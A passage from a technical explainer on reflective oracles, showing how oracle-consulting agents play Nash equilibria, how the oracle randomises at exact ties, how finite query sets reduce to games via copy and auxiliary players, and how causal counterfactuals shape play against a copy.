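3. With O′, the agents still play s_1 to s_n, which is an equilibrium. By Theorem 4.1, O′ is therefore reflective on the n comparison queries.
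4. Together, these queries and R include every query, so O′ is a reflective oracle, and the agents play the chosen equilibrium.

The third step works because the second cannot affect the comparison machines. Each E_i runs F, which never consults the oracle, and the other agents, which query it only about their own comparison machines. The second step doesn't change the answers to those queries, so the payoffs and the agents' strategies are the same under O′ as under O.

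The set of "all queries" can depend on the oracle, because a machine might halt with one oracle and run forever with another. A pair (M, p) could then count as a query under O but not under O′. Fallenstein and colleagues prove the existence theorem for the stronger reflection conditions, which also cover machines that may not halt, so R can include every pair (M, p) except the comparison queries.

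In January 2015, Fallenstein stated an earlier form of the existence theorem for partial oracles, which specify the answers to only some queries. Before an oracle could be built around the specified answers, they had to be true about the machines concerned no matter how the remaining answers were filled in. Equilibrium probabilities meet this condition because the comparison machines depend only on each other's queries. The 2015 paper's version allows any specified answers, even false ones, and leaves checking them until after the oracle is built.

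### An equilibrium with irrational odds

The construction covers equilibria with irrational probabilities, even though the machines' coin-flip instruction accepts only rational odds. A two-player game with rational payoffs always has at least one equilibrium with rational probabilities, but a three-player game may have none. Gambit Project's *Three-player game with a unique Nash solution in irrational strategies* gives an example with whole-number payoffs. The first player chooses top or bottom, the second left or right, and the third front or back. Each cell lists the three players' payoffs in order.

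| | Third plays front | Third plays back |
|---|---|---|
| **Top, left** | 3, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| **Top, right** | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| **Bottom, left** | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |
| **Bottom, right** | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 3 |

The first player gets a positive payoff only at top-left and bottom-right, and the second only at top-right and bottom-left. They are in effect playing a lopsided game of Matching Pennies, so both must randomise at equilibrium. The third player's action changes the size of their payoffs.

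Suppose the third player chooses front with probability r. The first player is indifferent between top and bottom only if the second plays left with probability (2 − r) / (3 + r). The second is indifferent between left and right only if the first plays top with probability (3 − 2r) / (4 − r). The third player has to randomise too. If it always played back, the other two would respond with odds that made front more profitable, and if it always played front, they would make back more profitable. Setting the third player's two expected payoffs equal gives the equation

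2r² + 23r − 9 = 0

The only solution between 0 and 1 is r = (√601 − 23) / 4, or about 0.379, which is irrational. Dividing all the payoffs by 3 puts them in the required range without changing the equilibrium. If action 1 means "front" for the third player, every reflective oracle must answer 1 to that player's query with exactly this probability. The reflection conditions allow this because the comparison machine returns 1 exactly half the time, and at that boundary the oracle can answer 1 with any probability, including an irrational one.

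### More actions and longer games

Theorem 4.1 covers players with two actions each, but the result extends to players who compare several actions in turn. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3, which makes all three actions equally good. Suppose a player first compares rock with paper, then compares whichever the oracle picked with scissors. If the oracle picks paper over rock with probability 1/2, and scissors in the second comparison with probability 1/3, the player chooses scissors with probability 1/3, and rock and paper with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 each.

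The same method produces any other equilibrium. When a new action ties with the current one, the oracle can switch to it with whatever probability makes the final odds match the equilibrium. When one action is better, the oracle has to choose it, which fits the equilibrium because an equilibrium strategy never uses the worse action.

Games in which players move many times need a more elaborate argument. Wyeth and colleagues prove that such a game has an equilibrium in which every player's strategy is a program with access to the reflective oracle, if an ordinary program can simulate the game's rules. Their proof uses the mutually referring programs described above. Each program computes a best response to the others after every possible history of play, even those with no chance of occurring, so together the programs form a subgame perfect equilibrium. This kind of equilibrium excludes strategies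 that depend on threats a player would not want to carry out.

### Players as ordinary parts of the world

F can contain any mechanism, as long as it returns an outcome with probability 1 whatever the agents do. For example, suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma includes a court. If exactly one player defects, the court takes half a unit of utility from the defector and gives it to the other player, so both end up with 1/2. If both cooperate or both defect, the court does nothing.

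Cooperation is now better by 1/6 whatever the other player does. It yields 2/3 instead of 1/2 if the other cooperates, and 1/2 instead of 1/3 if the other defects. Each comparison machine returns 1 with probability (−1/6 + 1) / 2 = 5/12. This is below one half, so the oracle answers 0 and both players cooperate. The agents are constructed by the same rule as before, but they are in a different world. We can work out the new game by calculating what F does with each pair of actions.

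If the court follows a fixed procedure, its effects are part of the payoffs. If a judge with its own utility function instead uses a comparison query to decide whether to punish, the world contains three best responders, and Theorem 4.1 describes a three-player game. In both cases, the first player's comparison machine runs the court's program as part of the simulation.

The opponent does not have to be rational. Suppose the first player in Matching Pennies faces a machine that plays heads with probability 0.6. Heads wins for the first player 60% of the time and tails 40%, so the comparison machine returns 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.6. The oracle answers 1, and the player chooses action 1, which is heads. The player would likewise bet on rain if rain had a 60% chance.

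When Fallenstein and colleagues deny that players are special, they mean that each agent just maximises expected utility in a world that contains other agents, and equilibrium follows from that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* has a similar aim, since the universes its agents consider possible include some with agents of the same kind.

The theorem names the agents A_1 to A_n to describe what they do together, but an agent doesn't use this list in its reasoning beyond what its model of the world contains. Agent i does need a version of that model, W_i, in which its own output can be replaced, so it treats itself differently from everything else in the world, but it treats other agents the same way as rocks and clouds.

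### Payoffs that depend on the oracle

F can also consult the oracle, and the game may then depend on how the oracle answers. Let T be a machine that asks whether it returns 1 with probability greater than one half, and then returns the answer:

T = O(T, 1/2)

T is the opposite of the liar machine, and several answers are consistent. T always returns 1 if the oracle always answers 1, and always returns 0 if the oracle always answers 0, so either answer is correct. The oracle can also answer 0 or 1 with equal probability, since T then returns 1 exactly half the time. No other probabilities satisfy the reflection conditions.

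Now suppose the court sits only if the oracle answers 1 when F puts the query (T, 1/2). Each of the three possibilities gives the players different payoffs:

| Probability that the court sits | Average gain from defecting | Probability that E_i returns 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1/6 | 5/12 | Both cooperate |
| 1/2 | 1/12 | 13/24 | Both defect |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Both defect |

Theorem 4.1 holds in every row because it fixes the oracle before defining the game. Under each oracle, the agents play an equilibrium of the game that results from that oracle's answers.

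Constructing an oracle for a chosen equilibrium takes more care in such a world. Suppose we want both players to defect, as they do when the court never sits, so we fix the answers to both comparison queries at 1. The existence theorem then gives truthful answers to all the other queries, but the answer to (T, 1/2) might be 1. Then the court would always sit, each comparison machine would return 1 with probability only 5/12, and the answers we fixed would be false. We can prevent this by also fixing the answer to (T, 1/2) at 0. The original construction avoids this problem because its F returns only the list of actions, so the payoffs are the same under every oracle.

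## Where the randomness of mixed strategies comes from

An agent with a reflective oracle can play a mixed strategy without deciding to randomise, because it does whatever the oracle answers and those answers can be random. The comparison machine includes a coin flip, but nobody runs the machine, so the coin is never flipped. If nothing else in the world is random, the oracle's answers are the only random events in the game.

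The oracle may randomise only when the two actions have exactly the same expected utility. Wyeth and colleagues find it surprising that mixed equilibria arise among Bayesian maximisers, because such agents never need to randomise.

When a player's two actions are tied, every mixture of them is equally good for that player, so the player's own query allows any odds of choosing one over the other. The other player's query narrows down these odds.

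### A lopsided game of Matching Pennies

In the standard game, both players choose heads half the time, so it is hard to see whose payoffs determine whose probabilities. Suppose instead that player 1 gets 1 for matching on heads but only 1/2 for matching on tails, while player 2 still gets 1 for any mismatch.

| | Player 2 plays heads | Player 2 plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
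| **Player 1 plays tails** | 0, 1 | 1/2, 0 |

Let action 1 be heads, and let p and q be the probabilities that player 1 and player 2 choose it. Player 1 expects q from heads and (1 − q)/2 from tails, so its comparison machine E_1 returns 1 with probability

(q − (1 − q)/2 + 1) / 2 = (1 + 3q) / 4

Player 2 expects 1 − p from heads and p from tails, so E_2 returns 1 with probability

((1 − p) − p + 1) / 2 = 1 − p

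The first probability equals one half only if q is 1/3, and the second only if p is 1/2. So player 1 is indifferent only if player 2 plays heads a third of the time, and player 2 is indifferent only if player 1 plays heads half the time.

A reflective oracle must produce exactly these odds. If q were above 1/3, E_1 would return 1 more than half the time, and the oracle would have to answer 1 to player 1. Player 1 would then always play heads, E_2 would never return 1, and player 2 would always play tails, making q zero. If q were below 1/3, player 1 would always play tails and player 2 would always play heads, making q one. So q is 1/3, which means player 2 is randomising. The oracle allows this only if E_2 returns 1 exactly half the time, so p is 1/2.

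The table shows what goes wrong with some other odds.

| p | q | E_1 returns 1 with probability | E_2 returns 1 with probability | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 1/2 | Player 1 should always play heads |
| 1 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 0 | Player 2 should always play tails |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | Player 1 should always play tails |
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | Player 2 should always play heads |
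| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Player 1 should always play heads |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | None |

The smaller prize for tails changes how often player 2 plays heads. If player 1 gets t for matching on tails, player 2 must play heads with probability t/(1 + t), which is 1/2 in the standard game and 1/3 here. Player 1 still plays heads with probability 1/2, as it does for any positive t. If it favoured heads because the prize there is larger, player 2 would always play tails.

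### Rock, Paper, Scissors by successive comparisons

With three actions, the player's probabilities come from two oracle answers in a row. In the earlier example, the oracle picked paper over rock with probability 1/2, then switched to scissors with probability 1/3. The second probability has to be lower because rock and paper must each win two comparisons to be played, while scissors must win only one.

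Suppose instead that the oracle used a fair coin in both comparisons, and score a win as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. Each player would then choose scissors half the time, and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. Against this opponent, rock has an expected utility of 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, and paper has 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The machine that compares rock with paper would return 1 with probability (3/8 − 5/8 + 1) / 2 = 3/8. The oracle would then have to keep rock every time, so it could not use a fair coin in the first comparison.

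Odds other than 1/2 and 1/3 also work. The second comparison is a different query depending on whether rock or paper won the first, and the oracle can answer the two queries with different probabilities. For example, it could pick paper over rock a third of the time, never switch from paper to scissors, and switch from rock to scissors half the time. Each action would still have probability 1/3. The reflection conditions therefore determine the strategy in this game, but they don't fully determine the probabilities of the oracle's answers.

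### Why the players choose independently

In a Nash equilibrium, players randomize independently of each other. The oracle's answers to separate calls are also independent. If two copies of the same program play Rock, Paper, Scissors and make identical queries, their answers are still independent, so they tie only a third of the time.

In the lopsided game, the players' choices are independent, so both choose heads with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and both choose tails with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Player 2 wins the other half of the time, when their choices differ.

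If the answers were correlated, player 2 might play heads only when player 1 did. The players could keep the same individual odds, with both choosing heads in the same game a third of the time and both choosing tails half the time. Player 2 would then win only a sixth of the time, but could win half the time by always playing tails. The comparison machines would not detect this, because each one runs the opponent afresh, so its output depends only on the opponent's overall odds. Both would still return 1 exactly half the time. Without independent answers, a player could pass this test and still have a better strategy available.

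### Odds that no fixed number of coin flips can produce

The oracle can also supply irrational probabilities, which the earlier three-player example required. *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities* (Orzech and Rinard, 2025) gives another game that requires them, with payoffs of only 0, 1 and 2.

In that game, action 0 is better for the third player by 2 if both of the others choose action 0, and worse by 1 otherwise. The third player is therefore indifferent exactly when the probability that both others choose action 0 is 1/3. At equilibrium, the first player chooses it with probability (7 − √13)/6, or about 0.566, and the second with probability (7 + √13)/18, or about 0.589. Both numbers are irrational, but their product is exactly 1/3, which makes the third player indifferent.

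For four or more players, Orzech and Rinard construct games whose equilibrium probabilities cannot be written exactly using only arithmetic and roots of any order. In their four-player example, each probability solves a polynomial equation of degree six.

A program that flips a fixed number of coins with rational odds can produce only rational odds. A program with no limit on flips can also produce irrational odds by drawing a random number digit by digit, as described earlier. But it must first calculate the right odds by solving the game, which an agent with a reflective oracle doesn't do. For Orzech and Rinard's five-player game, this calculation involves polynomials of degree 26 with ten-digit coefficients.

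### What a mixed strategy usually means

The traditional view is that a player with a mixed strategy deliberately uses a randomising device. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defended this as a way to conceal one's choice from an opponent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), this rationale makes sense in Matching Pennies but is less convincing when the players aren't direct competitors.

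The encyclopedia's example is a game called HiLo. Two players each choose high or low, and each gets 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. They would like to reveal their choices, yet in one of the equilibria each chooses high with probability 1/3. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 2/3, and because this indifference is enough for randomizing, a reflective oracle can produce this equilibrium too.

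John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that players can appear to randomise without doing so, a result economists call purification. In his model, each player's payoffs vary slightly for private reasons, such as mood. Players know their own moods but not each other's, and almost always strictly prefer one action. For almost all mixed equilibria, the game with these variations has pure-strategy equilibria that approach the mixed one as the variations shrink.

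Suppose each player in the lopsided game gets a private bonus for playing heads, equally likely to be anything between −0.1 and 0.1. At equilibrium, player 1 plays heads if its bonus is above about −0.003, which happens 51.6% of the time. Player 2 plays heads if its bonus is above about 0.033, which happens 33.6% of the time. If the bonuses range only from −0.01 to 0.01, the players choose heads 50.2% and 33.3% of the time. Each player's bonus determines its choice, but to an opponent who cannot see the bonus, the player seems to be following the mixed strategy.

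The result depends on the kind of variation, and Stephen Morris's entry on purification in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (2008) describes the conditions as strong. Harsanyi's variations are independent across players and come from a continuous range, so an exact tie has probability zero. Dean Foster and Peyton Young later used variations from a continuous range to prove an impossibility result about learning in games. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) extends the approach to games with several moves by varying the payoffs at every possible end of the game.

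Harsanyi's purification removes ties, so each player has a reason for its action and the randomness comes from the payoffs. With a reflective oracle, the payoffs can stay fixed, and the randomness occurs only because the tie is exact.

*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* (Reny and Robson, 2004) combines concealment with private information. Each player privately assigns some probability to the opponent finding out its mixed strategy. A player who fears this has a reason to randomise, because the opponent could exploit a definite choice. Any opponent can query the oracle about an oracle agent's action probabilities, but this gives the agent no reason to randomise, because it compares its actions while holding the opponents' programs fixed.

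Another view is that the probabilities describe what other players believe. Player 2 makes a definite choice in the lopsided game, and 1/3 is the probability that player 1 assigns to heads. The best-known statement of this view is by Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger in 1995. It avoids the question of why anyone would flip a coin, but it is less informative about what people do. In HiLo, both players can hold the mixed-equilibrium beliefs while one always chooses high and the other always chooses low. Neither is making a mistake, because each is indifferent between the two choices.

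With three or more players, this view also needs the others to agree about what each player will probably do. Aumann and Brandenburger obtain agreement by assuming that the players have the same prior beliefs and that their current beliefs about each other are common knowledge. Agents that share a reflective oracle agree for a simpler reason, since every comparison machine that includes player 3 runs the same program with the same oracle and so gives player 3 the same odds. These odds describe both what the others expect, as in the belief view, and how player 3 actually randomises, as in the traditional view.

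### Why an indifferent player mixes in the right proportion

A long-standing objection to mixed equilibria is that an indifferent player has no reason to choose the equilibrium odds. At the equilibrium of the lopsided game, player 1 gets 1/3 on average from heads, tails or any mixture of them, so it is hard to see why it should play heads exactly half the time.

Players that consult a reflective oracle randomize at the equilibrium odds because other odds would make some of the oracle's answers false. Suppose player 1 played heads 60% of the time. E_2 would return 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle would have to make player 2 play tails every time. E_1 would then return 1 with probability 1/4, so the oracle would have to make player 1 play tails every time too, which contradicts the assumed 60%.

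Player 1 never chooses its odds, so this argument needs no reason for it to prefer even odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes essentially the same argument for HiLo without an oracle. If one player believes that the other will choose high with probability 1/3, any strategy is a best response. But if both players' beliefs are correct, the other player's mixing is a best response only if the first player also chooses high with probability 1/3. That version assumes the beliefs are correct, while here the reflective oracle supplies correct beliefs.

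One could object that the definition of a reflective oracle simply assumes the right odds. By Theorem 4.1, an oracle is reflective on the players' queries exactly when their strategies form an equilibrium. For a single game, requiring true answers to these queries therefore amounts to requiring an equilibrium. The existence theorem doesn't answer this objection, because it proves that suitable odds exist without describing how anything would arrive at them.

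The reply is weaker once we consider more than one game. The reflection conditions don't mention players or payoffs, and they apply to every program at once. They make the liar machine's answer a fair coin for the same kind of reason that they make player 1's answer one here. The same oracle also gives the right odds in every version of the lopsided game, without a separate rule for each. If player 1's prize for matching on tails falls from 1/2 to 1/4, player 2 must play heads with probability 1/5 instead of 1/3. Player 2's own payoffs stay the same, but its query changes because E_2 includes player 1's program, which refers to the new payoffs.

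The oracle explains why players who predict each other correctly cannot use other odds, but it doesn't explain why their predictions are correct. Purification also gives each player a reason for the action it takes, but it too depends on correct predictions. With bonuses of up to 0.1, player 2's threshold for playing heads, a bonus of about 0.033, is right only if player 1 plays heads 51.6% of the time.

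## Building an oracle out of a game's equilibria

Theorem 4.1 turns the players of a game into oracle queries. In Theorem 5.1, Fallenstein and colleagues go in the opposite direction and use a finite set of queries to build an ordinary game whose equilibria give truthful answers to them. Since every finite game has an equilibrium, truthful answers must exist. For finite sets of queries, Nash's theorem therefore replaces the infinite-dimensional fixed-point argument used to prove the general existence theorem.

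The set has to meet two conditions, whatever the oracle answers:

- it is closed, meaning that the machines in it only put queries that also belong to it;
- it is bounded, meaning that no machine in it calls the oracle more than some fixed number of times, B.

The liar machine queries the oracle only about itself, so its query forms a closed set on its own, with B equal to 1. A machine that picks a query at random from an infinite list cannot belong to any finite closed set. A machine that repeats a query until the answer is 1 breaks the second condition, because nothing limits the number of calls.

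For n queries, the game has n(2B + 1) players with two actions each. Every query has one main player, who has B copy players and B auxiliary players. At any Nash equilibrium, the oracle is truthful if it answers 1 to each query with the same probability that the query's main player chooses action 1.

### Why one player per query is not enough

The reflection conditions resemble a choice between two payoffs. For the query (M_i, p_i), let main player i's payoff be p_i for action 0 and, for action 1, the probability that M_i returns 1. The player then has to choose 1 if that probability is above p_i and 0 if it is below, and can mix freely if the two are equal.

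But what M_i does depends on the oracle's answers, and therefore on the main players' actions, possibly including player i's own. Suppose the liar machine's query had only a main player, whose action served as the oracle's answer. The machine returns the opposite of the answer, so action 1 would make it return 0 and give the player a payoff of 0, while action 0 would give a payoff of 1/2. The player would always choose 0, and the oracle would always falsely answer 0, since the machine would always return 1. For the answer to be truthful, the payoff for action 1 has to depend on how often the player chooses 1, rather than on its choice in a single play of the game.

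Repeated calls cause another problem. The earlier liar machine that asks about itself twice returns 1 with probability 1 − x², where x is the probability that the oracle answers 1. A player acts only once, so one action would have to serve as both answers, and the formula would become 1 − x. This equals 1/2 when x = 1/2. With two independent answers, however, the machine would return 1 with probability 3/4 at x = 1/2, so the oracle should always answer 1.

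### Copies as independent samples

The copy players solve both problems. At equilibrium, each copy of main player i chooses action 1 with probability x_i, the same as the original. Players in a Nash equilibrium choose independently, so the copies' actions are independent samples of the oracle's answer. B copies are enough because no machine makes more than B calls.

To define the payoffs, Fallenstein and colleagues list every possible outcome of a machine's calls. The probability that M_i returns 1 is then a polynomial in x_1, ..., x_n. Each term is a constant times a product of powers of these probabilities, with no exponent greater than B. For example, a machine that makes the first query twice and the second once, and returns 1 only if all three answers are 1, has the polynomial x_1²x_2.

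The copies turn each term into a payoff. The term x_1²x_2 becomes a payoff of 1 if two particular copies of main player 1 and one copy of main player 2 all choose action 1, and 0 otherwise. On average, this payoff is exactly x_1²x_2. Main player i's payoffs are therefore:

- for action 0, p_i;
- for action 1, the sum of the constants of all terms whose copies all choose action 1.

A term with no powers has no copies to check, so its constant always counts. For the two-call liar machine, the polynomial 1 − x² has the constants 1, which always counts, and −1, which counts only if both copies choose action 1. The payoff for action 1 is therefore 0 if both copies choose action 1, and 1 otherwise.

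### How the auxiliary players force a match

The construction still has to make each copy behave like the main player it copies, so each copy plays a variant of Matching Pennies against its own auxiliary player. The copy gets 1 if the two choose the same action. The auxiliary player gets 1 if its action matches the main player's and differs from the copy's. Each cell lists the copy's payoff, then the auxiliary player's.

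| | Auxiliary plays 0 | Auxiliary plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Main plays 0, copy plays 0** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Main plays 0, copy plays 1** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Main plays 1, copy plays 0** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Main plays 1, copy plays 1** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

By Lemma A.1 of the 2015 paper, the copy and the main player choose action 1 with the same probability at every Nash equilibrium. Let x be the main player's probability and y the copy's. The auxiliary player gets 1 from action 0 if the main player chooses 0 and the copy chooses 1, which happens with probability (1 − x)y. It gets 1 from action 1 if the main player chooses 1 and the copy chooses 0, which happens with probability x(1 − y). The advantage of action 1 over action 0 is

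x(1 − y) − (1 − x)y = x − y

If y were less than x, the auxiliary player would always choose 1. The copy would match it, so y would be 1, which cannot be less than x. If y were greater than x, both would always choose 0, so y would be 0, which cannot be greater than x. So y equals x. Fallenstein and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering separately the cases where the main player mixes, always chooses 0, or always chooses 1.

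In ordinary Matching Pennies, both kinds of mismatch give the same payoff, so the odds are even. Here the main player's action determines which kind gives a payoff, so the copy's odds have to follow the main player's.

*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) had already used this kind of gadget. To copy the probability that a player chooses action 1, it adds two players, a copy and a helper. The helper bets on either the original player or the copy, and gets a payoff of 1 if the one it bet on chooses action 1. Betting on the copy is the helper's action 1, and betting on the original is its action 0. The copy gets 1 if its action differs from the helper's. If the copy chose 1 more often than the original, the helper would always bet on the copy, and the copy would respond by always choosing 0. The paper builds similar small games that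 add, multiply and compare probabilities.

Because every copy matches its original, action 1 gives main player i an expected payoff equal to the probability that M_i returns 1. Action 0 gives a payoff of p_i. Choosing a best response is therefore the same as meeting the reflection conditions for the query, and the theorem follows.

### The liar machine as a three-player game

With one query and one call, the game has 1 × (2 + 1) = 3 players. The main player gets 1/2 for action 0. The liar machine returns 1 with probability 1 − x, so for action 1 the main player gets 1 if the copy chooses 0 and nothing if the copy chooses 1. Each cell lists the payoffs of the main player, the copy and the auxiliary player.

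| | Auxiliary plays 0 | Auxiliary plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Main plays 0, copy plays 0** | 1/2, 1, 0 | 1/2, 0, 0 |
| **Main plays 0, copy plays 1** | 1/2, 0, 1 | 1/2, 1, 0 |
| **Main plays 1, copy plays 0** | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| **Main plays 1, copy plays 1** | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

By Lemma A.1, the copy chooses 1 with the main player's probability, x, so action 1 is worth 1 − x to the main player. If x were above 1/2, action 0 would be better and the main player would always choose it, so x would be 0. If x were below 1/2, action 1 would be better, so x would be 1. So x must be 1/2, and the oracle answers the liar machine's query with a fair coin, as before. The copy also mixes evenly, which it can do only if the auxiliary player does too. The game therefore has a single equilibrium, in which all three players choose each action half the time.

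The five players in the two-call version are the main player, two copies and two auxiliary players. The payoffs are all 0, 1/2 or 1, but the main player's equilibrium probability is irrational (1/√2).

### Two notations for one problem

Theorem 4.1 turns a game into queries, and Theorem 5.1 turns those queries back into a game. In the equilibrium of the lopsided Matching Pennies game, player 1 chooses heads with probability 1/2 and player 2 with probability 1/3. The two comparison queries refer only to each other, so they form a closed set. Each comparison machine runs the opponent twice, once for each action it compares, so B is 2 and the construction gives a game with 2 × 5 = 10 players. The main players' equilibrium probabilities in this new game are again 1/2 and 1/3.

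Eight of the ten players are unnecessary in this case. Neither machine queries the oracle about itself, and neither polynomial contains a power above 1, so each main player's payoff can depend directly on the other main player's action. Removing the copies and auxiliary players leaves a two-player game with the same incentives as the original, except that each player gains or loses half as much by switching.

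Theorem 5.1 states that equilibria give truthful answers, and the converse also holds. Given any oracle that is reflective on the set, the game is in equilibrium when the main players and their copies choose action 1 with the oracle's answer probabilities and every auxiliary player flips a fair coin. The main players play best responses because the oracle is truthful, the copies are indifferent because the coins are fair, and the auxiliary players are indifferent because the copies match their originals. For example, the game for the machine T, which returns whatever the oracle answers about T, has equilibria at exactly the three consistent values of x: 0, 1/2 and 1.

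For finite, closed and bounded sets, reflective oracles and Nash equilibria are the same thing in different notation, because we can always rewrite the reflection conditions as the equilibrium conditions of some game. This strengthens the earlier objection that the definition of a reflective oracle assumes equilibrium from the start. The oracle therefore cannot explain equilibrium in terms of something simpler, since whoever supplies it has to solve the game.

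### Finding the answers

Fallenstein and colleagues point out that the construction gives a practical way to compute the oracle's answers, since any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria will also find them. The constants in the polynomials have to be calculated first, which takes finitely many steps if every machine is certain to stop whatever the results of its coin flips and oracle calls. The method does not extend to a full reflective oracle, which would need a game with infinitely many players.

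The difficulty of computing equilibria also carries over. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding approximate equilibria is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of fixed-point problems with no known fast algorithm. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) proves this hardness even for games in which every player has two actions. Finding exact equilibria of games with three or more players is among the hardest problems in another class, FIXP, which Shimizu (2026) describes in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* as capturing exact fixed-point computation.

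An approximate equilibrium gives an approximate oracle, which is the starting point of *Distributed Cooperation*, a post about selecting good equilibria. Suppose players may choose an action up to 0.01 worse than their best one. The auxiliary player's advantage from action 1 is x − y, so the copy's probability can differ from the main player's by at most 0.01. In the liar machine's game, the main player may also misjudge its own two payoffs by 0.01, so the oracle's answer probability must lie between 0.48 and 0.52.

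No improvement in the method can remove the oracle's freedom at exact ties. Daskalakis and colleagues built a game that compares two probabilities, and its output can also be anything when the two are equal. They call such comparators brittle and note that no game can guarantee a particular output at a tie. The liar machine shows why. If a game could compare a probability with one half and always output 0 at a tie, we could feed the opposite of its output back in as the probability. An output of 1 would then require an output of 0, and the reverse, so the game would have no equilibrium, which contradicts Nash's theorem. A reflective oracle needs this brittleness in order to exist, whereas Daskalakis and colleagues had to work around it by averaging over many nearby points.

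Time limits are a natural way to obtain a finite closed set. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* explains why the limits must also apply to the machines that a query refers to. Otherwise a machine could simulate another program for a while, then ask the oracle about a version of itself with exponentially more time if the program had not finished. A chain of such queries could reveal the output of any program that eventually halts. The post therefore limits both running time and query length for every machine in the chain, which leaves only finitely many queries.

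The post only sketches why a suitable oracle exists, and a commenter objected that the argument was not rigorous. Theorem 5.1 can make it rigorous if we stop any machine that exceeds its limits and count its output as 0. The queries about these machines form a finite closed set, and the time limit also bounds the number of oracle calls. The resulting oracle is accurate about every machine that stays within its limits.

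## The causal decision theory inside the best response

Each agent's comparison machine replaces that agent's output and runs all the other programs as before. This is causal decision theory, which is why the agents play Nash equilibria. If the machine evaluates actions differently, the same kind of query can make two agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Holding the other programs fixed

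Decision theorists agree that the probabilities of outcomes can depend on the action, but they disagree about what kind of dependence matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists take the dependence to be causal rather than merely evidential. Carrying an umbrella is evidence that rain is likely, but leaving it at home doesn't prevent rain. A causal reasoner considers only what an action would bring about, while an evidential reasoner also considers whatever else the action would be evidence for.

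In a world with several agents, W_i(a_i) replaces only agent i's output, so agent i's action has no effect on the other agents' actions, which have the same distribution under W_i(0) as under W_i(1). The action can still affect later events, such as a court's ruling.

### What the theory assumes about untaken actions

Fallenstein and colleagues assume, rather than derive, the agent's model W_A(a) of what each action would lead to. They require only that W = W_A(A), so the model must be right about what actually happens. If the agent always takes action 1, this condition places no restriction on W_A(0).

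An agent can therefore satisfy the condition and still choose badly. In the world that pays $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1, suppose the agent's model is right about action 1 but wrongly predicts that action 0 pays nothing. The oracle then answers 1, and the agent takes action 1 and receives $15, as the model predicts. The condition holds because the agent never takes action 0, the only action its model is wrong about. The single-agent theorem also holds, because the agent maximises expected utility according to its model.

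With several agents, Fallenstein and colleagues fill this gap by having W_i(a_i) replace only agent i's output with a_i. Their Nash equilibrium theorem depends on this definition, because a best response is defined against strategies that stay the same when the player deviates. The causal counterfactual is an assumption of the theory, and the equilibrium result follows from it.

### An agent that meets its own copy

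The assumption matters most when two players run exactly the same program. Suppose both run A in a symmetric game, and let F(a, b) be the outcome for a player who chooses a while the other chooses b. A makes its usual single query, about this comparison machine:

E = flip((u(F(1, A)) − u(F(0, A)) + 1) / 2)

Both players make the same query, so they have the same probability of choosing each action. But E changes only one player's action and leaves the copy's unchanged. Therefore, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both copies defect, like any other pair of best responders, and get 1/3 each instead of the 2/3 they would get by cooperating.

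If we change only the counterfactual, so that the agent's model is W_A(a) = F(a, a), both outputs change together. Cooperation then leads to 2/3 and defection to 1/3, so the comparison machine returns 1 with probability (1/3 − 2/3 + 1) / 2 = 1/3. The oracle answers 0 and both copies cooperate. The condition W = W_A(A) also holds here, because the actual outcome is F(0, 0), which the model predicts for action 0.

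The condition excludes this model when the copies randomise, because two copies that play Rock, Paper, Scissors tie only a third of the time, whereas F(a, a) is always a tie. But when the copies always give the same definite answer, the condition allows both models, and whether the copies cooperate depends on which model is used.

In 2014 a reader asked Fallenstein whether the framework would lead to mutual defection in the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. Fallenstein replied that it would, since the agents play Nash equilibria, but added that this was not a recommendation.

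### Choices that still look best once made

Causal reasoners can use the evidence that their own choices provide. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, credits Richard Jeffrey with bringing an equilibrium concept, which Jeffrey called ratifiability, into the theory of individual choice. An action is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent has learned that they are taking it.

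Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, gives the idea a causal definition. Suppose a player assumes that it will choose A and then considers switching to A′. The expected utility of A′ from that point of view is

U_A(A′) = Σ P(B_i | A) × u(A′, B_i)

where the B_i are the opponent's possible actions. The choice of A is evidence about what the opponent will do, so the player conditions its beliefs on A. It then holds those beliefs fixed while it compares A with the alternatives. A is ratifiable if U_A(A) is at least as large as U_A(A′) for every A′.

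Harper applies this to Death in Damascus. A traveller can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death, an excellent predictor, looks for the traveller in one of the two cities, and the traveller's choice has no causal influence on which. Meeting Death has a utility of −100 and escaping has a utility of 0. Deciding on either city is evidence that Death will look there, which makes the other city seem better, so neither choice is ratifiable.

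Harper assumes that Death can predict which mixed strategy the traveller will use, but not which city it will select. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the cities is then ratifiable. It has an expected utility of −50 wherever Death looks, and no other odds guarantee an expected utility that high.

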